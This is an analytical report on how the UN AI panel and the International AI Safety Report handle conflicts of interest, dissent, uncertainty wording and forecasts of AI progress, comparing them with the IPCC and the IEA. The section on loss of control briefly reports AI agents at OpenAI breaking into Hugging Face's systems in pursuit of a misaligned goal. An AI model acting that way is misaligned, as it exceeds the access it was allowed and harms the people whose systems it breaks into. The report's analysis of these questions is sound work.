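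In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper's investigation. The UN's general position, given in the panel's FAQ, is that requiring members to disclose their interests helps keep the panel impartial, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Neither rule lets an outsider check whether a member's employer or a donor gains from a particular finding.

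The secretariat is also in dispute. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's digital office to run it and preferred a group of several UN agencies. According to the FAQ, the digital office coordinates it, with staff from two other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the digital office, because the office has its own policy aims. They also want pooled funding, so that no single donor pays for a particular output.

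The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while IPCC authors submit confidential forms that a committee reviews. The IPCC adopted its disclosure form in 2011, more than 20 years after it was founded. The IPCC (2026) still lists open questions about when nominees should submit the form, who may see it and how to handle a conflict without excluding the person.

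Publishing members' declarations of interest would suit the AI panel better than keeping them confidential. Much of the expertise is inside the companies under assessment, so excluding everyone with a tie to them would deprive the panel of people who know how the systems work. With published declarations, the panel could include these people and have them stand aside from findings that affect their employers. Some candidates would then refuse to serve, but the panel had far more applicants than seats.

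### What named dissent costs

Printing dissent can create false balance, making a fringe view look like half of the debate. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined articles on global warming in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Most climate scientists had accepted a human contribution well before 2002. A box of dissenting views in an official report could mislead readers in the same way, and a lobbyist could quote it without the rest of the report.

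Reporting disagreement without specifics can also create false balance. "Experts disagree" sounds like an even split, even when only two of 40 members dissent. An assessment should print the numbers, the dissenters' evidence and the majority's answer together. This works only if dissenters have to meet the same standard of evidence as everyone else. Otherwise the report will fill up with opinions.

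An employee of an AI company, or a scientist whose government watches such statements closely, may stay silent rather than face the personal consequences of signing a dissenting footnote. Elicitation helps because organisers can publish every answer anonymously. However, readers then cannot check whether an answer matches the interests of the person who gave it. A panel could ask for names when members dispute a fact and withhold them when members give probabilities.

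Dissent can also become a bargaining tool. When every member must agree, a single member can hold up the whole text to win a change. The right to add a footnote weakens that threat, because the others can publish despite the objection. But it also creates a smaller threat, since a member can offer to drop an embarrassing footnote in return for softer wording elsewhere. Deadlines strengthen both threats, and the UN panel must publish every year in time for a conference whose date it does not control.

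## How do the international AI reports describe the future now?

The two AI bodies project trends to a particular date, quote survey results that give probabilities, set out scenarios, and in places say only that something could or may happen. Neither gives its uncertainty words fixed meanings where readers would look for them. The survey results are the easiest to check later, but both bodies left them out of their executive summaries.

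### Uncertainty words without a scale

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define a likelihood or confidence scale anywhere in its July 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues do not define one in the introduction to the 2026 Safety Report or in its section on capabilities by 2030. Both teams still use some of the IPCC's words.

Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for several kinds of judgement. They forecast that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". They also use the word for guesses about the present and the past, such as that AI adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is likely still below 10%, and that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. And they write that safety measures will "likely" fail to prevent some AI incidents, which is close to certain, since they document incidents that have already happened.

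"Could" is harder to interpret because it has at least three meanings in the section on 2030. Computing power for the largest models "could" grow 125-fold, meaning analysts have found no hard limit in chips, energy or data. AI systems "could" complete software tasks lasting several days, meaning a trend line reaches that point. And decades of progress "could" happen in years if each advance in automated research makes the next one easier, a possibility nobody has measured. An official reading these three sentences can't tell how much evidence supports each.

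The executive summary uses both "plausible" and "could" in the phrase "plausible that progress could slow or plateau", though either word alone would have made the claim weak.

The writers use ordinary English and never promise calibrated language. Their use of "likely" can be defended on that basis, because readers without definitions put the word at about 67% in the experiments on IPCC sentences. The defence does not extend to "plausible" or "could", which have no usual number.

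The UN panel's wording is looser still. It writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they receive more freedom to act. The second claim gives the direction of the change but not its size. The IPCC's 2010 guidance allows authors who know only the direction of a change to attach a confidence level to it, but the panel attached none.

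### Trend lines to 2030

The best-known projection in the Safety Report extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, starting from 30-minute tasks completed about 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues write that if task length keeps doubling every seven months, AI will manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. A later passage in the same section gives 2027–2028 for the hours-long tasks.

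"By 2030" is also ambiguous, and at this growth rate a year makes a large difference. Half an hour at the end of 2025 becomes about 58 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) at the start of 2030 and about 190 hours (nearly five weeks) at the end of it. The success rate matters too. At 50% instead of 80%, the rate that the OECD used for its scenarios, the starting point in 2025 was 2.5 hours.

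Bengio and colleagues also sensibly warn that many professions would not accept a worker who fails one task in five, and that the test tasks leave out the incomplete information and collaboration of real projects. They add that AI systems do worse as tasks get longer, so reaching a dependable success rate may take new inventions.

None of these warnings addresses a logical weakness in the projection. Its condition is that task length keeps doubling, and its result is a longer task length, so the result follows by arithmetic whenever the condition holds, and the projection can never be wrong. A climate projection can fail even if emissions follow the assumed path, because it links two different quantities, emissions and temperature. A projection that tied task length to computing power could also be wrong, and researchers would learn something if it were.

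The section also gives inconsistent figures for growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) by 2030. The key points at the top give 125-fold, while the text below gives roughly 3,000-fold. Growth of five times a year would produce the first figure in three years and the second in five, but the key points do not give a starting date.

Bengio and colleagues also estimate that training becomes two to six times more efficient each year. They write that if progress continues at the upper bound, developers could reach a given capability with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But a sixfold gain each year for four years would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 1,300. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over four years implies a yearly gain of about 1.8 to 3.2 times, which is near the lower end of their range. A regulator who sets rules by the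 computing power used in training needs to know which figure they meant.

### What the forecasters said

The 2026 edition was the first in the series to include forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events. In one of its surveys, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI had passed both levels by mid-2026. The experts also expected the use of self-driving vehicles to be "limited" in 2030, with no figure given for "limited".

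The median forecast in the same survey was that training and running AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. This is a good forecast to publish because it gives a date and a quantity. But Bengio and colleagues do not give the spread around it, so a planner at a power company cannot tell whether these experts would have found 15% surprising. To check the forecast, someone will also have to separate AI's electricity use from that of other work in data centres.

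In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

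Bengio and colleagues do not state whose estimate rose to 18%. It cannot be the AI forecasting experts' median, because 18% is lower than their 20%. It may be the superforecasters' median, or a median for both groups together. If it is the superforecasters', they gave the condition a chance of roughly 44% at most, because they put the speed-up at 8% overall and 18% under the condition, and 44% of 18% is already 8%. This limit is rough because group medians do not always combine so neatly. An official deciding whether to prepare for automated research would want to know how probable the condition is, but the passage omits this. It also gives no closing date for the speed-up, only "the next few years".

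These percentages do not appear in the executive summary or the section's key points. A minister who reads only the summary learns that a dramatic acceleration is "plausible", but not that two groups of forecasters gave a tripling of the pace a 20% chance or less. The OECD's accelerating scenario is much milder than a tripling, so it could be more likely.

### What each edition does with the one before

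Bengio opened the January 2025 edition with a note on results announced after writing ended in early December 2024. OpenAI had reported that its new model, o3, did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. The note was honest and prompt, but readers had to work out which findings the new results weakened.

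Two short Key Updates followed that autumn. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The full edition of February 2026 used evidence published before December 2025. No further update appears to have come out since, so the series' latest assessment of the pace of AI relies on evidence about a year old.

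Each section of the 2026 edition has a passage on what changed since the previous edition. In the passage on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that developments "have largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the 2025 edition. They mention more capable and cheaper systems, investments in data centres, better agents and the wider use of AI in AI research, all of which support the statement. "Largely" implies some exceptions, but they name none, and they do not compare any statement from the 2025 edition with what happened.

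The 2025 edition would have been hard to contradict whatever happened, because it reported that experts variously expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. If progress had stalled, the next edition could have described events as consistent with the slow path. Bengio and colleagues matched events to the rapid path only after they knew the outcome.

They had the figures to check one trend better. Doubling every seven months would multiply task length by 3.3 in a year, close to the rise they report, from under 10 minutes to about 30. This check could not have tested the January 2025 edition, which came out before METR's measure, but it would have given the next edition a baseline.

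Other statements were dropped without being confirmed or withdrawn. The January 2025 edition warned that the water used to cool data centres could pose a "substantial threat to the environment", according to The Guardian's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The narrower 2026 edition leaves out environmental impacts, so readers cannot tell whether the authors still held that view.

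### The UN panel's undated futures

The UN panel lists "possible future" paths for AI in the short, medium and long term. In the short term it expects larger models, wide use of reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) and early agents doing real tasks. For the medium term it lists models that simulate the world and reason about causes, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robots, mature tools for inspecting how models work, and established rules for governing them. For the long term it lists agents that organise and improve themselves, "exponential acceleration of the technology", and AI as an economic actor that converges with quantum computing and biotechnology.

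The panel gives no dates, probabilities or conditions for any of the three lists. Much of the short-term list was already true in July 2026, when developers were selling reasoning models and agents. The medium-term list mixes what engineers may build with what governments may achieve. It includes established governance frameworks, which depend on political choices, and the panel warns in the same section that governance is not keeping pace.

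The panel also drops the word "possible" from its own summary of the section, where it writes that the field is advancing from today's reasoning models towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". A reader will take this as a prediction. The journalist Le Poidevin wrote that the report "foresees" self-improving AI embedded more deeply in the economy, which is a fair reading of the summary but stronger than the list supports.

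The two reports also seem to differ on what might slow AI down. The UN panel writes that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues judged that energy would likely not keep computing power from growing further before the end of the decade. Both can be true, since a shortage can raise costs without stopping growth. But the panel does not explain the difference, although Bengio helped lead both reports.

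### Medians for the economy

The UN panel is far more precise about productivity. Its forecasts concern total factor productivity, which is the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. Cautious estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to it over ten years, while intermediate estimates are that AI will raise GDP by 5–7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

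The panel then cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The median forecast for the United States is about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Unlike the panel's list of futures, this passage includes a date, a central estimate and a condition.

The panel describes the 1.2% in two ways. In the main text it is AI's contribution to productivity growth, and in a footnote it is productivity growth from all causes. If productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI, then AI adds 1.2 percentage points on the first reading but only 0.2 on the second. A finance ministry that used the wrong reading would misjudge AI's effect on growth by a factor of six.

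According to the same footnote, the experts disagree mostly within scenarios rather than between them. For example, one economist might expect growth of 0.5% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly, while another expects 2.5% and 3%. They differ by two percentage points in either scenario, but the scenario changes each forecast by only half a point, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would barely narrow the gap between them.

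From this the panel concludes that experts disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI, not about whether AI will advance. The finding shows only that they disagree about something other than the speed of AI, which might include how productivity would grow without it. The panel put this conclusion in a footnote, but it is still one of the most useful sentences in the report for an official, because it shows where more research would help.

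The panel also gives examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and the environment. The future course of AI capabilities is not among them, though the list may be incomplete. The panel therefore expresses doubt about the subject for which it has a survey, but not about future capabilities, for which it offers only an undated list.

### Loss of control in four texts

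Between January 2025 and September 2026, the two bodies described the risk of people losing control of AI four times, in terms that are hard to compare. The January 2025 report, as quoted in The Guardian, said that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity. The quoted sentence does not say how many experts held each view or define "modest".

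In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave no such split in their executive summary. They wrote that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk but are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. In July the UN panel said the risk was growing.

The fourth description followed the incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the panel's brief. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

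The February judgement and the September brief define loss of control differently, so the brief does not necessarily overturn the judgement. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that breaks its instructions and is hard to stop, but that engineers eventually shut down, could meet only the panel's definition. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the change in tone came from new evidence.

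### Which statements events could contradict

The table compares the main statements in the two full reports. A statement can be shown wrong if some observation by some date would conflict with it. A single probability needs a looser test, because an event given a 20% chance may happen even if the forecast was good. Readers can still judge whether the forecasters were well calibrated by looking at many such forecasts together.

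| Statement | Date | Probability | Condition | Evidence | Dissent reported | Could events show it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | 2030 | None ("plausible") | None | OECD scenarios | "Little expert consensus" | No, it covers every outcome |
| Safety Report: AI completes software tasks lasting several days | 2030 | None | Task length keeps doubling every seven months | METR's measurements | None | No, the result follows from the condition |
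| Safety Report: six years of progress in two | "Next few years" | 20% (AI forecasting experts), 8% (superforecasters) | None; 18% if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | Pilot survey | Separate medians for two groups | Yes, among many forecasts, once it has a closing date |
| Safety Report: AI solves 75% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems | 2030 | 50% | None | Expert survey | None | Yes, among many forecasts |
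| Safety Report: AI uses 7.4% of US electricity | End of 2030 | Median | None | Expert survey | None | Yes, among many forecasts, if someone measures AI's share |
| UN panel: agents complete tasks lasting days or weeks | "Soon" | None | Task length keeps doubling every four to seven months | One study | None | No, it has no date and follows from the condition |
| UN panel: agents organise and improve themselves | "Long-term" | None | None | None cited | None | No |
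| UN panel: US productivity figure of 1.2% a year | 2030 | Median | None; 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly | Expert survey | Yes, mostly within scenarios | Yes, among many forecasts, once the panel settles what the figure measures |
| UN panel: weak risk management leads to catastrophe | None | None ("may") | None | Examples from tests and misuse | None | No |

A statement that events cannot contradict may still be worth including. The warning about catastrophe helps governments decide where to look, and a list of scenarios can help them test a plan. But such statements add nothing to a panel's track record, because the panel will look equally accurate whatever happens.

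The four statements in the table that events could contradict all come from surveys, not from the report writers' own judgement. The Safety Report's writers and the 40 members of the UN panel had read more of the evidence than almost anyone, but neither group published its own odds on any of these outcomes.

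## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

Since 2022, AI systems have gained new capabilities sooner than most forecasts with specific dates predicted. Forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy have been more accurate, and those that failed more often predicted faster change than occurred. The International Energy Agency (IEA) erred in one direction for longer in its projections of solar power, and it defended the errors by saying that its scenarios were not forecasts.

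### Forecasts and outcomes

Two figures in the 2026 AI Safety Report were out of date before it appeared. One was the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath, which Bengio and colleagues gave as about 25%. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He puts the best score at 40% by the end of 2025, before the Safety Report came out, and at 94% by September 2026.

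Bengio and colleagues also gave a time horizon of about 2.5 hours at 50% success, although METR's longest measurement in January 2026 was already about five hours. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR updated its measure in November 2026, and recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from 2.5 hours to 40 takes four doublings. At the Safety Report's projected rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 28 months, but it took little more than a year.

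The longer figure is less certain. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it added longer tasks in the November update. METR also times only the people who succeed at a task, which understates the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%, equivalent to about two months of progress at most, so this hardly affects the comparison.

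A longer test comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also supplied forecasts to the Safety Report. Superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. The institute later reported that, across that question and three written benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

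AI experts have made large forecasting errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

The table also includes forecasts from Cotra, from the institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, and from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The last two rows are about work and the economy.

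| Claim | Who made it | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score is about 25% | Safety Report, February 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Out of date on publication |
| Best time horizon is about 2.5 hours (50% success) | Safety Report, February 2026 | About five hours by January 2026, about a working week by November 2026 | Out of date on publication |
| Olympiad gold in 2035 or 2030 | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | July 2025 | Ten and five years too slow |
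| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | Apparently September 2026 | About 28 years too slow |
| 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | Experts surveyed for the Safety Report | Passed by mid-2026 | Over three years too slow |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd, above the average of every group | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
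| Time horizon of 3 hours (80% success) by end of 2026 | Most of the institute's panel | April 2026 | Eight months too slow |
| Time horizon of 24 hours (50% success) by end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | About a working week, November 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least five months too slow |
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | About $65 billion | Too low |
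| AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Judged a miss | Too fast |
| No large effect on GDP or jobs by late 2026 | Most forecasters | None seen | About right |

### Who missed by most

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. A reader who expected whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

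Todd gives two reasons why forecasts were too low, drawn partly from personal mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Many forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% in one year and expects a later year to bring a rise from 10% to only 12% will guess far too low.

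Superforecasters' usual method probably made this worse. They start from how often something has happened before, which works well for elections and wars but biases their estimates towards slow change when a trend has just steepened.

The ranking should affect how an official reads the Safety Report, which printed the superforecasters' 8% chance of a dramatic speed-up beside the AI forecasting experts' 20%. The superforecasters have the worse record on questions about AI capabilities. But the record is short, and the forecasts in it are closely related. A single advance, training models to reason step by step, raised scores in mathematics and programming and helped sell the products, so a dozen misses may amount to two or three independent ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and most concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI has moved fastest.

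The record looks different in a scorecard that starts from famous predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts. Four had missed because their dates were too early: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's claim about agents. The forecast of an Olympiad gold came true.

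This conflicts with Todd's verdict less than it seems to, partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly optimistic. The site also selects for attention-grabbing claims, which are rarely predictions of slow progress. Three of its four misses were about people's jobs, and the hit was about a contest with a marking scheme.

### A forecast that moved in both directions

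The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to track how they have changed. Its two longest records are Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians up to January 2026. The April row applies the shift of about 18 months that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

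| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (joint forecast) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (joint forecast) |

Both forecasts moved later during 2025. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers. A new model in December put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) attributes much of that delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

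Newspapers overstated how much the *AI 2027* forecast had changed. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. *The Guardian* and others compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. Readers can make the same mistake when an assessment gives one year without explaining which kind of estimate it is.

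In April 2026 the forecasts began to move earlier. METR had revised its measure, and new models stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to four. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. One of the boldest public forecasts was therefore too fast, though it underestimated revenue. Parts of its description of mid-2026 were also wrong. For example, it described a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened.

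Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates for the automation of coding. This agreement made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these estimates to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

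The three methods had agreed partly because the same three people chose the inputs to all of them. In August they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. In November they were surprised by AI's contribution to research, which they had revised down the previous December.

They now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. The evidence for this revision is strong in one respect, since simple extrapolations that ignore METR's figure also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the largest single source of evidence is the redacted assessment of Anthropic. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, which its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine.

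Until August, the group had not made clear whether it was predicting what will happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. It now makes the second kind of forecast, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Those dates are therefore projections, and a deliberate slowdown would not refute them.

### Why benchmarks ran ahead of work

Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, but they underestimated how much people would use it. Most of the institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

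Part of the reason is how developers train and test the systems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. Most benchmarks also need checkable answers, so developers make the fastest progress on the kind of task that the tests measure.

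METR's tests also leave out the vague goals and teamwork of real jobs, and the people it times on the tasks know little about the project beforehand. METR's two-hour rating for a task is therefore closer to the time a new recruit would need than to the time an experienced employee would need. AI agents did much worse when evaluators judged their work as a whole than when evaluators used automatic checks.

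In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a writer and clean-energy investor, tries to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. He converted benchmark scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, a model with an eight-hour horizon on benchmarks would manage tasks of about 15 minutes in OpenAI's real work.

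If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam reports that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and the companies may not define success as METR does. But it fits the other evidence on programmers. In a METR experiment, AI sped up programmers by an estimated 4% to 20%, while Anthropic's employees, asked in April 2026, estimated their own speedup at about fourfold on average. METR thinks its experiment understates the gain, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even so, forecasts that rely on the employees' answers probably start too high.

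In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects appear. The gap could close if developers learn to train models on vaguer goals. Until then, forecasts of benchmark scores are a poor guide to employment, and a forecaster who predicts employment correctly may still have misunderstood the technology.

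### Nearly flat lines for solar power

For more than a decade, the central scenario in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly additions of solar capacity would stay roughly constant. Actual additions grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 100 in 2017 and more than 400 in 2023. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the successive outlooks on one chart, where their projections appear as nearly flat lines branching off the steeply rising curve of actual additions. Metayer, Breyer and Fell found in 2015 that the 2010 outlook had projected 180 gigawatts of total solar capacity for 2024, a level the world reached in January 2015.

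The lines were flat because the scenario counted only policies that governments had adopted or announced. Many solar subsidies had an end date or a target, and once a country met its target, it had little reason in the scenario to build more. The IEA also assumed that costs would fall more slowly than they did. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and lower prices persuaded governments and companies to buy more. Holding policy fixed left this feedback out of the scenario. Each new outlook started from a higher level and then flattened again.

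The IEA's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The central one assumes that governments follow their existing plans and shows where those plans would lead, so that governments can decide whether to change them. In 2019 the IEA renamed it from the New Policies Scenario to the Stated Policies Scenario, which describes the assumption more accurately. The defence is correct but incomplete. Governments did adopt further policies, so the assumption failed, much as emissions can depart from the path that a climate projection assumes.

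Policy changes would excuse the whole error only if the IEA's model, given the policies governments later adopted, had produced the additions that followed. That is doubtful, because the cost assumptions were also too pessimistic. The IEA also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy that it does call forecasts, and it has had to raise those repeatedly, by almost 30% in 2022 alone. Investors and ministries used the central scenario as a prediction because it was the most prominent number available. After several misses in the same direction, the IEA could have printed its earlier projections beside the actual additions.

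AI has a similar loop, in which AI systems help researchers build better ones. The Safety Report's projection of task length assumes a steady doubling time, so it leaves out this loop, just as the IEA left out the effect of cheaper panels on policy. This biases the projection towards slower progress while the loop is getting stronger. Limits on chips, energy or data would bias it towards faster progress.

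### Why a fixed correction would fail

The most common error in forecasts of AI progress has been to predict that systems would pass tests with checkable answers later than they did. A panel that noticed this might overcorrect by moving all its dates earlier, for example by halving the time to each milestone.

Such a rule would have to cover quantities for which forecasts err in different directions. Halving the forecast time to a large effect on GDP would have made a correct forecast wrong. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated the pace of AI progress but were too optimistic about some climate technologies, including how cheap hydrogen made with clean power would become.

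The direction of forecast errors can also change while the panel is calculating the correction. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's records showed events moving at 65% of the speed in its scenario. A correction based on that ratio would have moved its dates later, a few weeks before new models led the group to move them earlier. The IEA had repeatedly revised its solar forecasts upward, which might have suggested adding a standard amount to each new one. But in 2025 it cut its five-year forecast for renewable energy by about 5% after policy changes in the United States and China.

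Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd had corrected both errors described above by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. A panel that adjusted those later forecasts for the earlier bias would correct for the same error twice.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how a correction can go too far. In January, Cotra expected a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. If November's figure of a working week means 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be about half the outcome, and the March guess at least double it. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

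After a miss, a panel will do better to look for the cause and change that part of its reasoning than to apply a fixed adjustment. If it assumed that a recent speed-up would fade, it can give the newer trend more weight and state how much. If it left out a feedback loop, it can publish a second projection that includes it, as the IEA could have done for falling solar panel prices. A fixed adjustment would hide both mistakes and keep moving dates earlier even after the trend had slowed.

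## How can a report keep score and correct itself in public?

A panel can keep score by publishing forecasts with dates and probabilities, checking them when the dates arrive, and recording why it changes any of its statements. British law requires the country's official budget forecaster to check its past forecasts every year. Neither AI body does anything similar, although the AI Safety Report has issued short Key Updates between editions.

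### How fast a panel can publish

The biodiversity equivalent of the IPCC takes three years per cycle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, compared with six to seven for the IPCC and about one for the AI bodies. Longer cycles give outside experts time to read several drafts and object.

How outdated a figure becomes during review depends on how fast its subject changes. The world is warming by about 0.27°C per decade, so an extra year of review leaves a temperature figure about 0.03°C out of date. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a year of review leaves a figure for that length too low by a factor of eight, and even three months leaves it too low by a factor of 1.7.

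Since 2023, Piers Forster, who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on climate sensitivity, and dozens of colleagues have published a peer-reviewed paper each year called *Indicators of Global Climate Change*. It updates some of the IPCC's main figures using methods as close as possible to the IPCC's own, so reviewers can concentrate on the new data and any change of method.

One of those figures is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. In 2025 Forster and colleagues put it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. The world emitted about 200 billion tonnes in those five years. The other 170 billion or so of the drop came from revised estimates, mainly of the warming so far and the effects of other pollutants.

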